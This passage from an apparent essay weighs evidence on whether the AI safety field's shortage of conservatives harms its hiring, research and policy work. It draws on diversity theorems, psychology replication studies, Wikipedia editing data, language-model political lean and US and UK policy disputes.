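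The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem shows very little. It is false as stated, because it needs a further condition to rule out ties between answers, and once corrected, she says, it is trivial. She illustrates this with a pool of six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Choosing fifty solvers by throwing the die almost certainly produces a group that includes all six. Choosing 10,000 this way and keeping the fifty best almost certainly produces fifty copies of the same solver. Since copies of one algorithm do exactly what a single copy does, the theorem compares the whole pool with one of its members. Hiring is different, because an employer can't hire identical copies of her best applicant, and real people can divide up the work.

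Thompson also objected that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem can't explain its results. She reran it with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, which counts how many entries differ between two lists. These groups did worse than the median random group. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, and argued that the measure could just as well be labeled "hostility" and used to conclude that team members should hate each other.

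Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls most of Thompson's criticism incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) disagrees with her about randomness too. In its replication, random groups of nine beat the nine best individuals on 97.6% of 1,000 random problems. Groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible did significantly better than random ones. So diversity does seem to drive the result, though not the kind that Hong and Page measured.

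But Grim and colleagues also found limits to this result. On purely random problems, a problem solver that does well on one does no better than chance on the next, so the "best" ones are just lucky. When they made the values of neighbouring answers more alike, skill began to carry over from one problem to another. Once the values were similar enough, groups of top performers beat random groups by a small margin. Random groups did better again when there was a wider choice of step lengths. Diversity therefore seems most useful where there are many possible methods and past success is a poor guide to future success.

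Two later papers are more sceptical. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds counterexamples. It also proves a rival "ability trumps diversity" theorem from revised assumptions, which it presents as making the comparison fairer. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when.

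*Fatal errors* also criticises Hong and Page's "diversity prediction theorem", which says that a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. The theorem is always true, but it's easy to misread as proof that more diversity means less error. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people both guess 110. Adding a third person who guesses 40 makes the group much more diverse but moves the average guess from 110 to about 87, which is further from the truth.

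Hong and Page limit their original theorem to functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for answers, so it wouldn't be about politics even if it were beyond criticism. They warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Two progressives, one trained in neuroscience and one in formal logic, probably have more functional diversity than a progressive and a conservative who trained in the same machine-learning laboratory.

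### Political slant in psychology

Claims about political diversity need more direct evidence, and researchers have looked for it mainly in social psychology. The journal that published Duarte and colleagues' article also printed 33 commentaries on it. In *Sociopolitical insularity is psychology's Achilles heel* (2015), Redding agreed with the article and added that the arguments for political diversity are identical to those for demographic and cultural diversity. In their reply, *It may be harder than we thought* (2015), Crawford, Duarte and colleagues reported near-universal agreement that the field was politically homogeneous and that this sometimes harmed it. Most disagreement was over whether adding more conservatives would help. They conceded that increasing political diversity might be harder than they had expected, but still thought it worthwhile.

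Agreement among commentators doesn't measure political slant, and a list of bad studies can't show how common such studies are. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* describes a project in which thousands of people rated abstracts from social psychology. On average, they judged that the abstracts set out to explain conservatives more often than liberals and described conservatives more negatively. Psychologists who had forecast the results got both directions right but expected larger effects.

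In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) asked whether politically slanted findings are less reliable. They examined 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had later tried to repeat, with more than 1.3 million participants across the replications. Psychology doctoral students, and then a politically mixed online sample, rated the political slant of each article's findings. The researchers differed in what they expected to find, and they registered their analysis plan before working with the data.

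Psychology findings with a liberal slant were no less likely to replicate than others. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that research with a stronger slant in either direction was less likely to replicate, by 34% in the first set of ratings and 6% in the second. Those figures differ so much that this result looks uncertain. PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* notes that the sample included only studies with available replication data, so it doesn't represent the whole field.

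This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a left-leaning field produces unreliable left-leaning findings. But replication only tests whether the same procedure gives the same result again. The study of environmental "denial" might replicate perfectly, because people who are optimistic about natural resources would still agree with the same statements, yet it would still be unfair to label that agreement "denial". Replication also can't detect questions that nobody asked. Reinero and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against careless or wishful data analysis being a serious consequence of the skew, but they provide little evidence about the other mechanisms.

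### Mixed teams on Wikipedia

Psychology lacks politically mixed research teams to compare with uniform ones, but Wikipedia has hundreds of thousands of articles whose editors differ in their politics. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism or American conservatism. They measured the polarisation of each article's team of editors as the variance of those scores. A machine-learning model built by Wikimedia staff rated the quality of each article.

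More polarised teams wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science, after the researchers accounted for each article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 for science.

Those figures are for a one-unit increase in variance, which is the largest possible and would take a team from identical scores to an even split between the two extremes. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the regression used raw scores, a rise of 0.04 would improve the odds by about 12% for political articles and about 2% for scientific ones.

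The discussion pages suggest why the mixed teams did better. The most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. They also argued at greater length, had fewer toxic outbursts and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, such as those on neutrality and citing sources.

These results call for caution because editors choose what to work on, so good articles may attract people from both sides, or the editors willing to work with opponents may be unusually good. The political scores are also rough. Shi and colleagues checked them against a survey of editors, but the reported correlation of 0.35 with party identification comes from only 28 Americans. The quality model rates features of the text and doesn't check whether its claims are true. Still, it makes sense that the benefit would be largest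 for political subjects, and this is probably the most useful part of the study for AI safety.

### Research teams and immigration

Another experiment came closer to testing whether researchers' politics change their results. The organisers gave 71 research teams, with 158 members in all, the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers concluded that researchers' characteristics, including their politics, didn't explain the differences.

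Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. Borjas had suspected that the original analysis missed the way politics could matter, because it compared teams that used similar methods, and a team's opinions might have influenced which methods it chose.

| | Anti-immigration teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 |
| Average estimate, before adjustment | −0.019 | 0.014 |
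| Estimates that were negative and significant | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were positive and significant | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Average score from anonymous reviewers | 0.03 | −0.33 |

The other 31 teams held moderate or mixed views, and their methods got the best reviews, averaging 0.35. The unadjusted averages in the table are close together, but the gap between the two camps grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. That is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Combinations of five choices, including how to measure immigration and which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, though no single choice mattered much.

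Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed what looked like unusually direct evidence that researchers' opinions affect their findings. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, they reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but argued that the numbers depend on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau classified disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and those estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored the four teams, the effect was no longer significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, on the blog statsandsociety, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and couldn't distinguish the effect of ideology from zero in 81 of them. The other three were the original analysis and two close variants.

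In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. They had earlier reported a significant effect in 88% of the 883 versions of the analysis they ran themselves. The two sides disagree about which analyses are reasonable, so each can produce a long list of analyses that support its view.

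The dispute is unresolved, but the evidence of bias now looks weak. The effect is small in the raw data and grows only after adjusting for academic discipline, so there needs to be a good explanation of why discipline would have hidden it. Borjas and Breznau, who had described their work as exploratory, say that disciplines differ in their methods and politics, which is plausible but doesn't settle the matter. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a few coding decisions can change the answer. It also isn't clear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for the welfare state.

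Research outside this experiment also correlates with researchers' politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) linked economists' campaign donations and petition signatures to the text of their articles, and trained a program to predict an economist's politics from the writing. The program worked even within narrow fields of research. Economists' politics could have shaped their research, or their research could have shaped their politics, and the study doesn't show that either political side was wrong more often.

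### What could carry over to AI safety

Little of this research gives reason to expect politics to distort most technical alignment work. If a progressive and a libertarian train the same tool to detect deception in the same model, it should catch the same share of lies for both. Researchers make many choices in machine learning experiments, such as which benchmark to use and when to stop, and they can choose in ways that favour the result they want. But they usually want their own method to work, which has nothing to do with how they vote. Others can often rerun the code fairly quickly. On Wikipedia, the association between political mix and article quality was also weakest for science.

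A variety of technical approaches may be very valuable in alignment, since nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable systems. Grim and colleagues' random groups did well in roughly this situation. But party politics is a poor guide to technical approach, so a funder who wanted more approaches would do better to look for them directly.

Some technical work does have political content. Researchers have to decide which chatbot answers count as harmful, whose judgements to train the chatbot on and what a politically neutral answer would look like. A team with uniform politics could easily write its own opinions into a test of harmfulness, much as the psychologists did with environmental "denial". The test would still give repeatable results, so repeating it would not reveal the bias.

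The arithmetic of shared error applies directly to forecasting, because forecasters often average their estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty effective altruists estimate how much computing power AI companies will use in 2028, and that their errors correlate at 0.1. Their average would be about as accurate as that of seven independent forecasters. If the same twenty estimate whether a Republican Congress will pass a law on AI safety, and hardly any of them know a Republican, the correlation might be 0.5, and their average would be about as accurate as that of two. Nobody seems to have measured the real correlations. Whatever their politics, forecasters can learn from their errors on questions that resolve within a year or two, but they can't do this for the probability of a catastrophe decades away.

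Governance research looks the most exposed to the effects of political uniformity. As in immigration research and social psychology, values influence which questions researchers ask, and a quick experiment can seldom settle a dispute. Someone who studies whether to license AI developers has to judge how far to trust regulators, and whether power is more dangerous in the hands of companies or the state. Americans divide on these questions partly along party lines. The communities around AI safety are less uniform on them than the scarcity of conservatives suggests, because many rationalists are libertarians and AE Studio found a wide spread of views on liberty among alignment researchers. Their shared errors are more likely to concern religion, tradition, national loyalty and how conservative voters and officials will react to a proposal.

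Adding conservatives to a governance team wouldn't automatically correct those errors. The Wikipedia editors worked under detailed rules about neutrality and sources, and they argued a great deal. The rationalists' norm against partisan argument might keep a mixed team civil, but it could also discourage the kind of arguments that seem to have improved the articles.

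## Evidence from AI safety on talent and research choices

Evidence about psychologists, immigration researchers and Wikipedia editors is only indirect evidence about AI safety researchers. There is a fair amount of data on hiring in AI safety itself, but much less on whether politics affects the field's research.

### How many people the field may be missing

AI safety organisations mostly hire computer scientists and engineers, and also want security specialists and people who know how governments work. Good figures on these groups' politics are scarce. American professors of computer science and engineering lean left, though much less than professors of sociology or English. Military veterans, who hold many jobs in security and defence, lean Republican. Just over a quarter of the American postgraduates in Gallup's data are conservative, so a quarter is a reasonable but rough guess for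 the right-leaning share of Americans qualified for these jobs.

If a quarter of qualified people lean right and they enter AI safety at one-twelfth the rate of everyone else, the field loses about 23% of the entrants it would have if everyone entered at the same rate. The factor of twelve is what remained of effective altruism's political skew after accounting for age and awareness. At equal rates, 25 of every 100 entrants would lean right. At one-twelfth the rate, only about 2 of those 25 enter, which leaves 77 entrants. In general, if a share s of qualified people lean right and they enter at a fraction k of the rate of everyone else, the loss is s × (1 − k).

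On these assumptions, 2.7% of entrants lean right, close to the 3% of alignment researchers who were conservative in AE Studio's survey. But other assumptions fit the survey about as well. The table gives the loss for several combinations, with the right-leaning share of entrants in brackets.

| Right-leaning share of qualified people | Enter at 1/12 of the usual rate | Enter at 1/5 | Enter at 1/2 |
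|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% (0.9%) | 8% (2.2%) | 5% (5.3%) |
| 25% | 23% (2.7%) | 20% (6.3%) | 13% (14.3%) |
| 40% | 37% (5.3%) | 32% (11.8%) | 20% (25.0%) |

A field in which about 5% of people lean right could have lost 5% or 37% of the people qualified to join, depending on their politics. Surveys of machine-learning engineers and security specialists would narrow that range, but better surveys of AI safety researchers wouldn't help much.

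The 23% is also a poor guide to how many people the field could gain. If a friendlier reception doubled the rate at which right-leaning people enter, from one-twelfth to one-sixth, the pool would grow by less than 3%. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, so this would add about 30. However, the one-twelfth comes from data on effective altruists, and conservative students at New York University were slightly more interested than others in careers reducing AI risk. A field that recruited directly from engineering departments might lose far fewer conservatives.

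A smaller pool also does less damage when employers can already choose among many good applicants. If the missing people also applied to a fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants, it would have about 30% more applicants and would accept 2.3% of them. If ability follows a bell curve and selectors could measure it perfectly, the average fellow's ability would be about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. The real gain would be smaller because, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) points out, even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

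### Whether applicants are the limit

Few employers in AI safety are short of applicants, yet some posts stay empty for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance.

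AI safety is mainly short of experienced people. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a research fellowship, in late 2025. They told him that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so organisations hire only people who need little supervision. More than ten hiring managers gave a similar account in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised roles at eight organisations in June, of which 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

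AI may make the imbalance worse. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, because AI agents can do more of it and experienced engineers are better at spotting badly designed code.

The fellowship's own figures suggest that a lack of mentors hasn't held it back. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of mentors rose by 75% and the number of fellows by only 22%. Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. But mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, and some of those who applied to mentor may have been unsuitable.

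Money seems to be a minor problem for the best-known organisations. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it lacked talent rather than money. Less established groups may find money harder to get. According to Zurek, the field's few grantmakers often leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them.

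Adding a few hundred right-leaning graduates to the applicant pool would therefore achieve little. The field could gain a lot from right-leaning people with twenty years' experience, especially in information security. In one analysis that Zurek cites, nearly half of the AI company jobs on a popular job board required security skills, but very few programmes train people for this work. Many security specialists trained in the armed forces or intelligence agencies, where conservatives are much more common than on LessWrong.

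The field's hiring methods may work against such people. Teichman found that employers put most weight on having worked with an applicant or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the non-profits most worried about existential risk as "a small world", and an outsider is unlikely to know anyone in it. Five people on the hiring side, interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, described judging applicants' values by the events they had attended, the programmes they had joined and the vocabulary they used. A commenter who had spent most of a 20-year public health career in government said several people had told them that former officials are too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work.

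These habits have nothing to do with party, and they would exclude a progressive civil servant as readily as a conservative colonel. But they probably exclude more conservatives overall, because fewer conservatives know the two communities.

Some programmes now recruit more widely. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) sought people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including policy professionals and technical researchers without machine learning experience. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals, a group that probably includes more conservatives than AI safety does, though the fellowship isn't aimed at them.

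### Where politics could enter the research

Several questions in AI safety overlap with disputes between political parties, or within them:

- **Whose values a system should follow.** Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so someone has to choose the raters and write their instructions.
- **How far to trust governments and companies.** A researcher who distrusts regulators may prefer safeguards that developers run themselves, while one who distrusts developers may want outside inspectors.
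- **Competition with China.** A slower pace looks much more dangerous to someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster.
- **Concentration of power.** Strict rules could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or one government.
- **Fairness.** A system can treat every individual by the same rule and still produce unequal results for different groups, and the left and right tend to disagree about whether that is unfair.

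Policy papers have to answer several of these questions at once. Two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, led the work on *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which proposes ways to prepare the United States for AI that automates AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while keeping international cooperation possible. They also want to avoid regulation that could concentrate power in a few companies. A China hawk and a pacifist could agree with them on every technical fact and still rank these aims very differently.

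The same disagreements can affect which technical projects seem worth doing. Fist and colleagues want faster work on tools that would let countries verify compliance with an AI agreement without trusting each other. Building these tools is an engineering problem, but someone who thinks no such agreement could hold will see little point in solving it.

Trust in companies also affects how people read technical results. After four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Although neither the measurement nor the arithmetic is political, readers who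 distrust large companies, on the left or the right, will probably give the conclusion less weight.

Most technical researchers don't face political questions in their daily work. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside it. Neither has much to do with party politics. Respondents who wanted more varied expertise asked for psychology, neuroscience, game theory and law. One complained that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominate alignment, a gap that psychologists of any political leaning could fill.

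There is some evidence that the make-up of the field affects its agenda, but it concerns sex rather than politics. A representative of MATS compared the interests of 719 applicants to its 2024 and early 2025 programmes. Men were more interested in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a model's internal workings, and women in governance and cooperative AI. The representative thought this difference might reflect the subjects they had studied. In AE Studio's survey, women favoured "controlling" AI systems less than men did, and "coexistence" with them more.

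If politics works in a similar way, a shortage of conservatives would lead the field to neglect some topics without making its experiments worse. The closest evidence so far is AE Studio's finding that a researcher's score on liberty helped predict their view of an AI pause.

### The split between safety and ethics

The division between AI ethics researchers and people who worry about extinction from AI is much better documented than the field's political skew. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about minorities, and many of them think that fears of extinction draw money and attention away from those harms. Critics on the other side reply that demands for "justice" are often too vague for engineers to build into a system.

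In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. By keywords alone, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

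Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The two groups are similar in size, so random pairing would give roughly half. The 83.1% figure probably makes the split look cleaner than it is, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These two figures produce exactly 83.1% overall if the count ignores the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one field.

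Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a smaller gap. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. This figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so dependence on a few hubs seems to be mostly a feature of the whole network. Comparing these results with those for two other neighbouring subfields would help show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

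The separation is between two professional specialisms, AI safety and AI ethics, rather than between political camps. Roytburg and Miller had no data on anyone's politics, and the two fields could separate in this way even if every author voted the same way. AI ethics draws partly on critical theory, so its researchers are probably further left than safety researchers. Closer ties between the groups might therefore make the combined field less conservative.

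But the study suggests that safety researchers can lose touch with people who disagree with them for reasons other than party. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests a system represents. This gives some support to the claim that AI safety lacks critics on the left as well as conservatives.

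### Why language models lean left

If developers' politics influence their products, the influence may show in chatbots' answers. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, tested seven models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, on twelve measures of political ideology. Across these measures, the models' answers averaged 13% further left than the models' own estimates of how a typical politically active American would answer. ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, while Gemini had no measurable lean. Neuman and colleagues also found a dozen earlier papers that reported a leftward lean and none that reported the opposite. Companies have since released newer models, which may answer differently.

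Neuman and colleagues suggest four causes:

1. The text that models learn from comes disproportionately from urban, college-educated and Western sources.
2. After this initial training, companies adjust the models using human ratings, and raters tend to reward answers that are inclusive and avoid harm.
3. Academic ethics relies mostly on universal principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm, which fit liberal views better than appeals to loyalty or authority.
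4. Companies want to avoid controversy, and answers based on care and fairness are the least likely to provoke a backlash.

A comparison of two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model tested the effect of the later adjustment, known as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version scored 11% further left on average, but most of that difference comes from a single scale, on sexism, where the two versions differed by 95%. On the other eleven scales, the average difference was only about 3%, and the fine-tuned version was further right on four of them.

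The sexism result may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement rather than a political lean. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers expressed strong agreement with every statement on that scale, and also with a statement that the country needs "a mighty leader". Fine-tuning could have removed a general tendency to agree without changing any political lean.

Neuman and colleagues deny that programmers' personal preferences explain the models' leftward lean, and dismiss talk of a conspiracy among Silicon Valley coders as a "fevered and false belief". But they had no data on programmers' politics, so they couldn't test the more plausible idea that people with similar views write instructions for raters that seem neutral to all of them. DeepSeek's leftward lean is some evidence against Silicon Valley's politics as the main cause, since a Chinese company built the model. But DeepSeek and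 the Silicon Valley companies may have trained their models on much of the same text.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Progressives and conservatives would each write guidelines for rating the same model's answers, and a politically mixed group of raters would apply both sets. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of ratings and compare the results. Unless such a study finds a difference, developers' politics are a possible but unproven cause of the lean.

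### Politics and the quality of alignment work

No study seems to have linked alignment researchers' politics to the quality of their work. AE Studio asked researchers about their politics but released the answers anonymously, so nobody can match them to papers.

Comparing the work of conservatives with everyone else's would be almost hopeless at present. If 20 of about 600 technical researchers were conservative and reviewers scored everyone's work without knowing who wrote it, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large, at nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Comparing progressives with everyone else would be much more practical, because those two groups split alignment researchers about 55 to 45. With the same 600 people, that comparison could detect a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if it found no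 difference, the field could still be neglecting some questions.

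## Case histories from policymaking

Technical researchers can mostly work without persuading politicians, but people who want laws or treaties can't. Any harm to AI safety from the shortage of conservatives should therefore be easiest to see in how officials and lawmakers have treated the field. Since 2023, opponents have attacked effective altruism by name in several public disputes. In other cases, conservatives have favoured caution about AI, or Democrats have opposed it.

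Money, industry interests and plain disagreement with the proposals could also explain most of these events. A rough test is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if half of the people making the same proposals had been Republicans.

### Early disputes in Washington, London and California

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was helping to pay for AI advisers across Washington. Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to distant catastrophes. They also suspected that the fellows would favour licensing rules that protected the leading AI companies from competition.

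The funder's ties to those companies made the suspicion easier to believe. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic.

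*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on effective altruists in Washington, describes "a small army" of them dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Some observers it quotes thought the movement had become a cult. The complaint at the time was that effective altruists had too much influence, which doesn't fit well with the idea that their politics kept them out. More Republican fellows wouldn't have removed the questions about who was paying them. That December, Politico reported that large technology companies were also funding AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association, and critics worried about undue influence there too. Outside money seems to have been enough to cause suspicion, even without an unusual philosophy behind it.

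The next dispute was about ideology, though still not about party politics. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings and had founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month, and no wave of resignations became public.

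The objectors worked for a Democratic administration. They seem to have worried that someone with strong beliefs about AI catastrophe wouldn't measure the risk neutrally. A conservative with the same beliefs would presumably have worried them just as much.

Christiano had an easier time with British Conservatives. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had set up with £100 million. That November Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

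So one of the field's earliest and most useful partners was a conservative government, even though the field has very few conservatives. But Sunak had his own reasons for working with it. He wanted Britain to lead the world in something important, and an institute that tested models with the companies' cooperation let him do that without new regulation, which he said he wouldn't rush into. British Conservatives are also less religious than American Republicans and had no equivalent of the American quarrel over "woke AI". Labour kept the institute after the change of government in 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute the next year.

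In California, the decisive opposition came from Democrats. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California. Elon Musk, who had recently endorsed Trump, supported it.

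Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, although its sponsor was a senator from his own party. He argued that rules based on a model's size would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The politics of the bills' supporters had hardly changed in that year, so he probably signed the second bill because its requirements were weaker and companies opposed it less.

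### The split on the American right

Republicans have controlled the White House and Congress since January 2025, but they disagree about AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides them into three camps.

The sceptics, who largely overlap with the populist right, worry about jobs, children, local communities and the power of a few companies. They include Senator Josh Hawley and two governors, Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox. The optimists, or tech right, include the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. They want AI to advance as fast as possible, partly to stay ahead of China. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to government. Most elected Republicans belong to a third camp that favours business and dislikes regulation. It usually sides with the optimists but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay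 more for electricity.

The sceptics developed much of their case without help from AI safety researchers. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI policy, compared unrestrained AI development to a runaway train that was already harming children, workers and communities. Many sceptics draw on Christian social thought and welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI. Others remember how globalisation hurt factory towns. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, thinks wealthy technology companies want to impose "technofeudalism".

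Few secular researchers in Berkeley would think of making the case this way. Most of the case doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, which limits the alliance. A sceptic might be satisfied once the law kept children away from chatbots and towns could refuse data centres, but those measures would do little to prevent extinction.

The sceptics had their clearest success in July 2025. Republican leaders had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a weaker version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed striking the moratorium, which the Senate voted to do by 99 to 1.

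This vote is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than the count suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and Tennessee's musicians, whom a state law protects from AI imitations of their voices. Other Republicans were defending the right of states to make their own laws. AI safety groups also lobbied against the moratorium, but so many others did that it's hard to say whether the safety groups made any difference. The vote does show that Republicans would oppose the tech right when they had their own reasons to.

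The moratorium's supporters soon tried again. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override them. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) describes Sacks, who has since left his formal role, as a lead architect of the March proposals. Smith objects that the proposals omit algorithmic bias, transparency and environmental damage, which are mostly concerns of the left.

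Sacks also coined the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for a network of organisations linked to effective altruism. He argues that these organisations push for regulation that would make the United States less competitive. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups.

Sacks is right that a few donors with similar ideas have paid for much of the field, but this doesn't mean the people they fund are insincere. As a venture capitalist, he also had professional reasons to prefer light regulation. He could have made the same charge against a network of Republicans, but politics matters more in his other complaints. In a December 2025 post that Smith quotes, he called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Someone who already thinks of AI rules as a left-wing project will probably find it easier to dismiss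 a safety proposal if its authors are on the left.

### Attempts to persuade Republicans

AE Studio, the alignment company that lobbies Republicans, had tried to prevent this. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes the company's meetings during 2024 with representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. Its staff began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, then moved on to security weaknesses at the major AI companies and Chinese theft of trade secrets.

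AE Studio reports that people in these meetings regularly came to see AI as a serious problem and then began to propose measures themselves, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute and Pentagon preparations for AI as capable as people. They also liked the idea of a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio found "significant receptivity" when its staff approached Republicans "as authentically in-group", and it advised others not to pretend to be conservative.

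If the account is accurate, it's some of the most direct evidence that the messenger's politics matter. But AE Studio also changed the message, talking about national security and American leadership and asking for research money instead of restrictions. A progressive making the same pitch might have done as well, and there was no comparison group to test this. AE Studio also acknowledges that it had an interest in the result, because it already works on the sort of neglected research it was recommending. And an enthusiastic meeting carries much less political risk for a politician than a vote against an industry.

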